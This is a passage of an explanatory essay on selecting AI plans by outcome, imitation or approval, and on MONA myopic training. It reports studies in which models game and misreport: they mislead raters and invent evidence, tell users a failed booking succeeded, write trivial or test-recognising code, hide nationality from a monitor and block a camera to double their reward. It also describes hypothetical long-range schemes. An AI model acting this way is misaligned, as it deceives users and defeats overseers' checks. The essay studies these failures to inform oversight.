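As with quantilizers, the safety of officials' ordinary plans is weak evidence that a plan better than any official has written would be safe. A system that faithfully imitates officials might answer a request for such a plan with an ordinary plan introduced as an exceptional one.

Telling a text predictor that the document it is predicting was a great success can lead it to write a better one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines ways of using such predictors, including to predict plans that would reduce the danger from AI. It warns that asking for a better document means supposing something less likely, which adds to "simulation risk". The predictor may conclude that the document's most likely author is a dangerous AI, and then write what that AI would write.

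Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor estimates that dangerous AIs wrote 10 of the million existing plans and people wrote the rest. If the office asks for a plan as good as the best tenth of human plans, about 100,000 human plans qualify. Even if all 10 AI plans also qualify, the chance of getting one is about one in 10,000. If the office asks for a plan so good that only one human plan in 100,000 matches it, 10 human plans and 10 AI plans qualify, and the chance rises to one half. If it asks for a plan better than any human's, only the AI plans qualify. *Conditioning Predictive Models* finds the approach more promising while the predictor assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. It treats the possibility that the predictor is itself a deceptive agent as a separate risk.

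Imitating people doesn't even guarantee that a model's ability stays at human level. Bengio and colleagues note that language models learn from nearly everyone's writing rather than one person's, so they can combine knowledge that no single human has. They can also run as many copies, search faster than people and write their own tools. Some of the resulting plans stay close to familiar work. For example, a plan might combine what refrigeration engineers know with what midwives know, and each group could check its own part. But no group could check a plan this way if it depended on ideas no human has had.

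Scientist AI would have an advantage here, because it would estimate what is true instead of what people would write. It could estimate the chance that a plan unlike any in its data would succeed, though with more uncertainty. Someone would still have to find that plan among a vast number of others. A search guided by the chance of success uses either the handover score or the execution score, depending on how the question treats the staff.

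### Testing the process

The remaining difficulty is telling which kind of selection a planner uses. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world in another way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because the same rock would be there if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices for profit is an agent, because it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers cared less about cost.

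In one example, a mouse is on ice with a square on either side of it. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has had time to learn this, it will choose left. That change shows that the mouse was going right to get the cheese.

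The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, although its designers would have built a different one if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. This matters for AI because a network whose training has ended generally isn't an agent by their definition, while the training process is.

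Suppose that only the effects of the health office planner's documents change. The developers repeat the training and selection under the changed effects, using the same score. The table shows whether the planner would print a different plan.

| What the planner selects for | If nurses reacted differently to its documents | If parents reacted differently to the nurses' visits |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of handing the plan over | Yes | Yes |
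| Outcome if the staff follow it exactly | No | Yes |
| Success in an imagined district | No | No |
| Resemblance to a competent official's plan | No | No |

"Yes" here means that the plan would change if the difference were large enough to change which plan scores best. Selection by the handover score is therefore an agent toward both nurses and parents, while selection by the execution score is an agent toward parents only. The other two scores pass the test as long as they contain no information about the plans' real effects.

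That information can get in quite easily. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal for systems that recommend online content. Such a system might learn to push people toward extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict, so the proposal scores each recommendation on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks. But if developers built the user model from records of how people had responded to recommendations, a change in people's responses would change the model and then the recommendations, so the system would still be adapting to its influence on people. An imagined district has the same weakness if its imagined nurses are based on records of how real nurses reacted to the planner's earlier documents. An imitator also has it if the office adds only the planner's successful documents to the files the imitator learns from.

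The result also depends on what the investigator includes. If the developers are free to change the score as well, all four planners may count as agents, for the same reason as the thermostat and its designers. Kenton and colleagues warn that leaving out the real goal can make the steps leading directly to it look like goals. An investigator who recorded home visits but not vaccinations might conclude that home visits were the planner's goal. Repeating a large AI system's training under changed conditions would also be expensive, so people may have to reason about the result or try the test on smaller systems.

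The test applies to the process that produced a plan, not to its text. Two processes can produce identical copies of plan B even if only one of them would have added a threat if threats worked. An official can't tell the copies apart by reading their forty pages, and needs to find out how the developers trained the system and what score it used.

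## Selecting plans by human approval

Officials at the health office will read the forty pages anyway, so developers could use the officials' opinions to select the plan. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents". In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, describes this as picking the action that the operator would consider best "upon reflection".

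For the health office, the score would be:

score = rating the head of the office would give this plan after long thought, before anyone carries it out

Coverage affects this score only through what she expects the plan to achieve. The planner has to predict her opinion, but it relies on her foresight about clinics and families and on her values. If concerts outside the clinics would double attendance but she would think the idea silly, the planner won't recommend them. Christiano made the same point about chess, where a player that pursues a win makes moves that are actually good, while Arthur makes moves that Hugh thinks are good.

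Arthur therefore acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so whichever of them is less able limits the result. Christiano thought this limit was worth accepting because mistakes would do less harm. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. But if Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur just acts carelessly too, and Hugh soon notices. Arthur also has no reason to make people depend on it, unless Hugh would rate that highly.

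Christiano proposed improving the overseer and the AI together to get plans better than Hugh could judge alone. Hugh would use AI assistants to rate a slightly better version of Arthur, which could then help him rate the next one. Christiano hoped the overseer would only need to be a little smarter than the system at each step. For this to work, the overseer must have any important information the system has about an action.

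Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how much worse one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives across. If Hugh would give a detour 0.999 even when the bridge is sound, the detour has the higher expected rating, and Arthur takes it.

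### Approval as an outcome

In the second session of the 2021 debate, Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky would object to training a planner on feedback because nothing would ensure that it learned to write really good plans rather than plans that get really good feedback. Yudkowsky's own version of the objection was that approval is itself a result, so the planner is still steering toward a result.

He is right if the score is whether the real official signs. That score works like the handover score, with a signature in place of 95% coverage, and flattery or an invented ministry rule can raise it. Christiano's definition avoids part of the problem by basing the score on what the official would say under ordinary conditions. He suggested something like her opinion after a few hours at her desk. Bribing or frightening the real official then doesn't raise the score, but a passage that would mislead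 the imagined official still does.

Even so, a planner that aims only to get the official's signature is indifferent to what happens in the district afterwards. It has no reason to take over the ministry's budget to make sure coverage reaches 95%, but it also has no reason to avoid harm that the official wouldn't notice.

A reader of Christiano's essay imagined running a simulated Hugh for every possible action, showing him a description of the action and recording his approval on a dial. The reader predicted that this search would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. Someone replied that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences, and that ideally he should be smarter than whatever generates the actions. The same person conceded that a long enough search will find actions he misjudges, even if the generator is stupid. A forty-page plan is a long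 sequence of actions, so the health office would be using approval to rate whole sequences, which is the less favorable case.

Christiano also suggested making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed, so that Arthur would do a calculation because Hugh would approve of doing it. Arthur then wouldn't look for errors in Hugh's ratings. Another reader couldn't see how this removed the errors instead of moving them down one level. This objection seems fair, since Hugh would also have to judge calculations he may not understand.

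### Turner's objection

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that developers shouldn't try to make an AI want high evaluations of its plans. He compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. Only the second child gains by fooling his mother, or even his own mental picture of her. Likewise, an AI that wants a high rating for its plan to make diamonds cares about the rating rather than the diamonds, so it looks for whatever makes the grader give a high number, including the grader's mistakes.

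Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader able to withstand an equally intelligent AI, and about 90% confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the AI. He expected the problem to be mild for an approval-directed agent with a small set of simple actions. Once an action could be three paragraphs of English, he expected a smart agent to find some that seriously fooled the overseer.

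His objection doesn't apply to every use of ratings. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best isn't searching for the plan that would feel as good as possible. He also distinguishes a system that wants reward from one that rewards have shaped, because training changes how a system thinks and may lead it to care about something other than the reward. He accepted another exception that the AI researcher Evan Hubinger had pointed out. A grader is safe if it gives high scores only to a few plans that people have already chosen, though it then can't help anyone find a better plan.

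Turner would prefer an AI that cares about diamonds directly. Such an AI has no reason to fool the grader about diamonds, but it has an aim of its own, which tool AI was supposed to avoid. A planner that cared about vaccinated children might still mislead the official about its plan's effect on the road budget. A reader doubted that developers can always avoid optimizing against a learned score, for example when there is no human behavior to copy and the system can't practise enough by trial and error.

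### Filtering, training and searching

An official's rating has very different effects depending on when it enters the process. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans a planner writes would go badly wrong. The head of the office reads each plan and refuses 8 of those 10, along with 18 of the 90 good ones. She approves 74 plans, of which 2 are bad, which reduces the share of bad plans from 10% to under 3%. This works as long as the bad plans haven't been selected for their ability to get past her.

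If developers use her ratings as a training signal, they adjust the planner to produce more of the kinds of plan she rates highly. The planner may learn to write better plans, but it may also learn that she likes confident forecasts and seldom checks the appendix. If she then refuses only 4 of the 10 bad plans, the share of bad plans among those she approves rises to about 8%. Arnold raises this possibility in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* and is unsure whether training an oracle to print only reasonable-seeming plans would make matters better or worse.

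A planner could also predict her rating of a million drafts and print the one with the highest prediction. If that draft is a bad plan, she would be unusually unlikely to recognise it as bad. Arthur and the AI in Turner's objection both choose plans this way. Many developers combine prediction and training in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a "reward model" to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well on it.

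On the podcast AXRP (2025), host Daniel Filan discussed combining approval with training that counts only the current step, so that a planner gains nothing from tricks whose benefits come later.

### The best-rated of 100 plans

Approval can mislead even when nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose the official's rating of each plan is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

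The combined rating has a spread of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 spreads above the average, so the best-rated plan scores about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of that score, about 1.8, comes from the plan's quality and the other half from the official overrating it.

Choosing by approval is still well worth doing. Plans chosen at random have an average quality of 0, and an official who made no errors would average 2.5. But anyone who treats the winning score as the plan's actual quality will expect a plan twice as good as the one they get.

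If the errors have a spread of s, the winner's average quality is about 2.5 / √(1 + s²):

| Spread of errors | Winner's rating | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

Averaging four officials' ratings halves the spread of errors if the officials err independently. It does not reduce errors they share, such as a tendency to overrate plans with colourful maps.

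Expert ratings of research proposals suggest that real errors can be larger than in the example. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares experts' novelty ratings for 98 proposals, most of which had two ratings. Splitting each proposal's ratings into two groups gives scores that correlate at only 0.262 on average. If errors were as large as quality, two single ratings would correlate at 0.5. A correlation of 0.262 implies errors about 1.7 times as large as quality, and the best-rated of 100 proposals would then have a true quality of about 1.3. That figure is a rough estimate, and it is too high if the experts share some mistaken tastes.

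Having more plans to choose from helps as long as the errors follow a bell curve. With a million plans, the winner's quality rises to about 3.4. But suppose one draft in a thousand contains something like the invented ministry rule, which adds 10 to the official's rating and nothing to the plan's quality. With 100 drafts, the chance that any contains such a passage is only about 10%, and the winner's average quality is about 1.6. With 10,000 drafts, about ten contain one, and one of those ten will almost certainly win. The winner's average quality is then about 1.1, so drafting a hundred times as many plans makes the result worse.

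A planner that looks for such passages doesn't rely on chance to find one, and it can include one even if it makes the plan worse. A passage that lowers quality by 4 but adds 10 to the error still raises the rating by 6.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared experts' opinions of research ideas with what happened when other experts carried them out. The ideas were about prompting language models. Experts had written 19, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Forty-three researchers each received a random idea from their chosen topics, without learning who had written it, and spent an average of 103 hours testing it and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, wrote 181 reviews.

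On a ten-point scale, the average scores changed as follows:

| | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on both measures. Afterwards they scored lower, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that the AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores did.

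The best-of-100 effect can't explain this, because the researchers assigned ideas at random instead of picking the highest-rated ones. The executors' mistakes don't seem to explain it either, since reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The first reviewers apparently overrated the AI ideas as a group. Their errors seem to have added nearly two points to a typical AI idea's score, whereas errors in the best-of-100 example average out to zero.

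The reviewers' comments suggest one reason. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked whether it would be interesting if it did. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed when comparisons were missing or a method needed a lot of computing. Some of the AI ideas were also too ambitious to carry out fully in three months. Six proposed having people judge the results, which the executors replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out these six didn't change the findings. Another idea required data that didn't exist.

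Early ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards, with a correlation of −0.32. Each group had only about 20 ideas, so these figures are very uncertain. Si and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other kinds of research, let alone to vaccination campaigns.

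Experts may be better at judging whether a plan is feasible than whether it will achieve much. *HARPA* (2025) describes a system that writes research proposals designed to be easy to test. Experts rated its proposals as more feasible than those of an earlier system, and in automated experiments its proposals produced 20 successes, compared with 11 for the earlier system.

AI judges can err in the same direction as people. *HindSight* (2026) reports on 200 research ideas written using only literature from before a certain date. The more novel an AI judge considered an idea, the less likely it was to match a paper published later (correlation −0.29). An idea may be good even if nobody publishes it, so this is weaker evidence than running the experiments would provide.

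Developers can sometimes avoid relying on opinions by trying every plan. In a follow-up study, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose ways of training small language models and then run the experiments themselves. The systems used results from earlier rounds to develop their next ideas. On a mathematics task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student solution from a Stanford course. On another task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1.

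Selecting plans by results can also go wrong. During early development, the models repeatedly changed the system they were training in ways that gave it access to the text it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this. When the researchers trained a model using the results as a reward, its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas didn't, because it settled on a few simple ones. A health office can't run several hundred two-year campaigns to see which works, so it will have to rely partly on opinion.

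### Training that misleads raters

Nobody had trained the system that generated the research ideas on its reviewers' ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training does reward approval. One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained both to score well on stand-ins for human judgement. For programs, the stand-in was passing the two simplest tests, because people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

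People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. When an answer was wrong, people became much more likely to accept it:

| Task and training score | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, score from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
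| Questions, score from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, score from simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed harder ones. Raters spent about as long on its programs as before, or slightly longer, so they weren't being lazier. Models trained on true correctness instead became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed score, rather than training itself, probably caused the problem.

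The models were small by today's standards, and the raters had little time. Even before training, the raters were wrong on the questions over 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. An official with a week to read a forty-page vaccination plan should do better, although there is no answer key for such a plan.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied assistants trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.

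In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some rewarded the assistant for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the assistant learned to recognise them from hints about their character, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language often missed the change. Using AI judges to remove bad conversations from the training data helped somewhat, but the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

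Real people may not give hints about their gullibility as clear as those the simulated users came with. But the experiment shows why checking a sample of plans may not be enough. Suppose a planner writes honest plans for 98 health offices and manipulative ones for the two most trusting. An auditor who reads ten of the 100 plans at random has about an 81% chance of seeing neither manipulative plan.

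### Help for reviewers

AI systems could help the official judge plans. A critic could search a plan for flaws and report that the ministry has no rule about closing clinics. Two systems could also debate in front of her, each arguing for a different plan and trying to expose the weaknesses in the other's. Wen and colleagues (2024) listed critics and debate among the ways to help raters, but noted that researchers had seldom tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors.

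She could also compare plans side by side. If she overrates every AI-written plan by two points, the error doesn't affect which of two such plans she prefers. Comparing them can also help her notice an unusual step, such as paying a firm for each child in the register when the other plan pays for each child whose vaccination an independent nurse has confirmed.

People can be poor at predicting results even when they only have to compare two options. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two research ideas had performed better in published tests. Five experts judged each of 45 difficult pairs, and their majority was right on 48.9%, no better than chance. Some were misled by ideas with complicated mathematics that didn't work. A language model trained on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, and given relevant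 papers to read, was right on 64.4% of the same pairs. The model got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The trained model was right on 77% of a much larger set, while leading models of the time did no better than chance without such training. It also reached 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas, including AI-written ones, that researchers had already carried out. This is encouraging because the model learned from which ideas had worked rather than which ones people had liked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained this way can match or beat leading ones, but it doesn't show how much they help people choose ideas in practice. A planner that searched for ideas such a model rated highly could also learn to exploit the model's errors.

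Eric Drexler's open agency model, proposed in 2023, divides the work among AI systems and people. Some systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose between them, and further systems carry out limited tasks. No single system has to both propose plans and judge them, so any trick in a plan has to get past critics that developers reward for finding it.

How much this helps depends on whether the critics make different mistakes. If three critics each miss 20% of tricks, fewer than 1% get past all three when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when they all miss the same ones. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that language models used as judges can favor their own outputs and reward style. This suggests that critics built from the planner's own model would be a poor choice, though critics that helped the planner would be even worse.

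Christiano describes a similar arrangement for training. Developers check a random sample of a planner's decisions very carefully, with the help of supervising AIs, and use the ratings as rewards. Suppose a trick earns 1 point when a decision isn't checked, and a check always catches it. If developers check one decision in twenty, a penalty of more than 19 points makes the trick unprofitable on average. If checks never catch the trick, no penalty can make it unprofitable.

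### When checking is easier than finding

A plan can be very hard to find but easy to check. Finding a route that lets one mobile team reach 60 villages on a fixed supply of fuel could take a long search, but anyone with a map can add up the distances. The official can also check that the nurses' hours fit their contracts, that the refrigerators hold enough vaccine and that the plan states the ministry's rules correctly. In each case the official knows what to look for and can confirm it with a measurement or a document.

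Checking a plan is harder when it depends on how people will respond. A small trial helps if the effect appears quickly. The office could open evening clinics in two villages for a month and count the children who come.

A planner may also recommend something that works for reasons nobody can easily explain. Suppose it recommends sending reminders nine days before each appointment because of patterns in ten thousand districts' records. An official can't confirm the recommendation by reasoning about it, but she can approve it if reminders have worked at that interval elsewhere. Christiano considered it an open question whether AI assistants could help people understand everything their AI systems understand.

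Ruling out harm is harder than confirming a benefit. The official can confirm that a route saves fuel by checking one thing, but to confirm that a plan does no serious harm, she has to consider everything it might affect, including things she hasn't thought of. A trial won't reveal harm that comes later or only at full scale. A supply contract may work well for two years and then prevent the office from buying a better vaccine in the third. A critic can warn her about that contract if its terms are in the plan, but not about a side agreement that the supplier will ask for after she has signed.

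## Planners trained to look only one step ahead

The head of the health office might rate every proposal carefully and still train the planner to mislead her, if one proposal can make it easier to get later ones past her. Suppose the planner proposes how to measure coverage and then writes a plan that the office will judge by that measure. She would rate an independent survey 0.8 and the district register 0.6. Later, a plan judged by the survey would score 0.58, while a plan judged by the register could score 0.95, because staff can raise the measured coverage by removing names from the register.

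Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score and the scores that follow:

credit for step i = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here r is a step's score, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later scores. If γ is 1, proposing the register scores 0.6 + 0.95 = 1.55 in total, and proposing the survey scores 0.8 + 0.58 = 1.38. Training therefore teaches the planner to propose the register, although the head of the office prefers the survey.

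A myopic learner credits each step with its own score only:

credit for step i = rᵢ

This is the same as setting γ to 0. The survey now wins by 0.8 to 0.6, though the head of the office is no better at spotting tricks than before. With these scores, the register wins whenever γ is above about 0.54.

### Three kinds of short horizon

The formula describes a short training horizon, in which later scores don't affect what the system learns about the present step. People also call a system myopic if it gives no weight to later results, and so would never accept a worse rating today to get something next year. A plan can also be short-sighted, for example if it covers only next week's clinics.

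A planner can have one kind of short horizon without the others. If the head of the office gives her highest ratings to documents that look two years ahead, a planner with one-step training will learn to write two-year plans. Language models likewise write coherent paragraphs, although their basic training only has them predict the next piece of text. Conversely, a system that issued one short instruction a day but received credit for coverage in month twenty-four would have a strong incentive to arrange things in the first week that raise coverage in the second year.

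It is harder to tell whether one-step training also produces a system that doesn't care about later results, because training doesn't directly determine what a system cares about.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method at Google DeepMind whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It works as follows:

1. The AI sees the current situation and outputs one step, such as a monthly proposal.
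2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI, rates how useful the step seems for everything that comes after it. The overseer doesn't wait to see what the step leads to.
3. The step takes effect, and the AI moves on to the next one.
4. Training treats each step as a complete task. It credits the step with any immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, and uses later rewards only to adjust later steps.

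The overseer's approval replaces the sum of later rewards. An AI trained this way can learn to prepare for the future, but training encourages only the preparations the overseer thinks worthwhile. Christiano's approval-directed agents had a similar purpose, and MONA turns the idea into a procedure researchers can test.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a theorem about what an AI has an incentive to control. An AI has an incentive to control something if its action can change that thing and the change could raise its score. Under ordinary training, this includes every later situation and reward, while under MONA it includes only the present step's effects and ratings. An AI trained with MONA would gain nothing by setting up a trick for next month, even if it knew how to make the trick undetectable. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

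### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, then wrote a program and received a score for passing them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for correctness, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The model was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

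With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. On AXRP, David Lindner, one of the researchers, gave the example of a program that should count the items in a list. The test checks only that an empty list gives zero, and the program passes by returning zero for every list. The model scored well on its own tests but badly on thorough tests that it never saw. When trained using MONA with the same ratings, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

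Filan asked why one-step training didn't also produce trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the AI rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, and said the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. The overseer therefore has to rate the honest step at least a little higher, but doesn't have to recognise a trick. If the head of the office rated the survey and the register equally, one-step training wouldn't shift the planner from whichever it already tended to propose.

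In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

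The model with ordinary training scored nearly perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the loan as small compared with a Welsh applicant's income, but stressed how little money an English applicant with identical finances had left each year. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA reached about 70% accuracy, the best possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

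The remaining experiment used a simple game on a four-by-four grid, in which the AI should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the AI can block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes for twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the results from data that the original team had released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
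|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues started with an AI that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than just keeping the AI from discovering the trick.

They also tried horizons between one step and the whole game. Longer horizons made the AI more likely to block the camera, but also helped it complete the task when the overseer's ratings were unreliable. A longer horizon was safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. Developers of a real planner won't know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

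The approval in the table's MONA column came from a program that could already play as intended. Heath replaced it with simple models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the AI never blocked the camera, but it did what it should only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the AI for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An AI that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell whether an imperfect overseer would still prevent cheating once the AI became competent.

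All three experiments rewarded cheating by design, so losing some of the measured reward was no real loss. When the measure is accurate, MONA reduces real performance. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct most cheating in them.

### Where the foresight comes from

Suppose the head of the office rates monthly proposals by what she expects them to achieve. She expects home visits to raise coverage quickly and doesn't know how overworked the nurses are, so her ratings teach the planner to propose plan A. The planner may be able to predict that the nurses will probably ignore plan A, but using that prediction wouldn't improve its ratings, so the long-range steering comes from her forecast, including her mistakes.

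Now suppose she waits until month twenty-four and rates each early proposal by the coverage figure in the register. Training still treats every proposal as a separate step with γ at 0, but each rating now depends on the final result. If the planner proposed in month one that a firm that is paid for each registered vaccination should also keep the register, that proposal gets a high rating when the figure reaches 95%. The office is selecting by outcome again, even though its training procedure is still myopic.

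Farquhar and colleagues produced this failure in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then used that decision's score as approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed copy's decisions followed the hints.

They list six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. For the health office, these would be:

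| How the head of the office rates a proposal | What guides the planner |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether it would help her finish the campaign herself | Her foresight, limited to what she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful it will be if the planner continues | Her foresight |
| She relies on expert forecasters or a prediction market | The forecasters' foresight |
| She finishes the campaign herself in a simulation | Simulated results of her own decisions |
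| The planner finishes the campaign in a simulation | Simulated results of its later proposals |
| She waits until the real campaign ends | Real results |

Better forecasters can make the ratings less safe. In a market on the register's figure, some traders might notice that the firm has a reason to inflate it, and bet on 95%. The head of the office would see a confident forecast of success and approve the proposal without knowing why the traders expected it to succeed.

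Her own forecast can have the same problem. In a 2020 argument against myopic training that Filan raised on AXRP, Ngo imagined an AI that writes a book. A reader judges the opening paragraph by imagining the finished book, and predicts that the book will sell well without realising it will be propaganda for AI, so the reader's approval rewards the beginning of a long scheme. Lindner accepted that such a scheme could earn the highest possible approval, but thought training was unlikely to discover it, because the early steps would have to look better than honest ones for some other reason.

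Filan wasn't convinced this would be so rare. The danger comes from an overseer who correctly predicts a high score without seeing how the AI will get it. An overseer who can't foresee the high score won't reward the scheme, and one who sees how the scheme produces the score will reject it. Lindner found it hard to think of realistic cases, apart from prediction markets. Filan suggested a business or program that the AI sets up to pursue a stated goal. The firm that is paid for each registered vaccination would be a realistic case.

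### When one document is enough

If the head of the office gives a forty-page plan one rating, training treats all forty pages as one step, so an instruction for month one can earn credit by making the forecast for month twenty look better. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does nothing about cheating within one step. In their programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. They discouraged this with a penalty for long programs.

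A step in that experiment could contain up to 4,096 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. At about four characters per token, a plan of 80,000 characters would fill roughly five such steps, so a single step can already hold a fairly elaborate scheme.

For a planner that writes one document per request, one-step training is therefore the same as selecting whole plans by approval, and it can reward the same tricks. It adds protection only between requests, because the planner has no incentive to write this year's plan so that next year's will be easier to get approved, or to make the office depend on its advice.

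The office could get more protection by requesting one month's instructions at a time. Suppose a scheme moves the register to a new department in month one, hires a firm paid according to the register's figure in month six, and tells the firm to tidy the records in month twenty. Ordinary training could reward moving the register for the inflated figure it led to, while one-step training rewards it based only on what the head of the office thought of it.

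But a single month's instructions can do lasting harm, for example by signing the office up to a ten-year supply contract. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah mention a similar risk, that an AI might take one step that commits its future selves to its own goals. Training wouldn't reward this, but it might not prevent it.

The MONA paper recommends making each step small enough that overseers can judge it accurately and that no single step is unacceptably dangerous. Lindner argued on AXRP that a short step gives an AI fewer ways to trick people and less chance to lead them into situations they don't understand. This is a good argument for dividing a plan into short steps, but an office that asks for the whole plan at once loses that benefit.

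### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, had earlier proposed building AI systems out of small tasks that people understand, and supervising the reasoning in each. People could then use AI on long projects without waiting years for results to train it on. Stuhlmüller and Byun also hoped to avoid rewarding an AI for whatever raised the final score.

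OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes a related approach in mathematics. Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its written reasoning, instead of on its final answer as in outcome supervision. OpenAI reports that process supervision improved performance and that it directly trains the model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

Rating each step isn't enough if later rewards still affect earlier steps. In the loan experiment, the monitor rated both models' summaries, but the model with ordinary training also got credit for the decisions its summaries made possible. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to earn money by sending fraudulent emails containing malicious code. If a monitor penalises the code, ordinary training may teach the AI to compress it so the monitor misses it. One-step training shouldn't, because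 a compressed file looks no more useful to the overseer than an uncompressed one.

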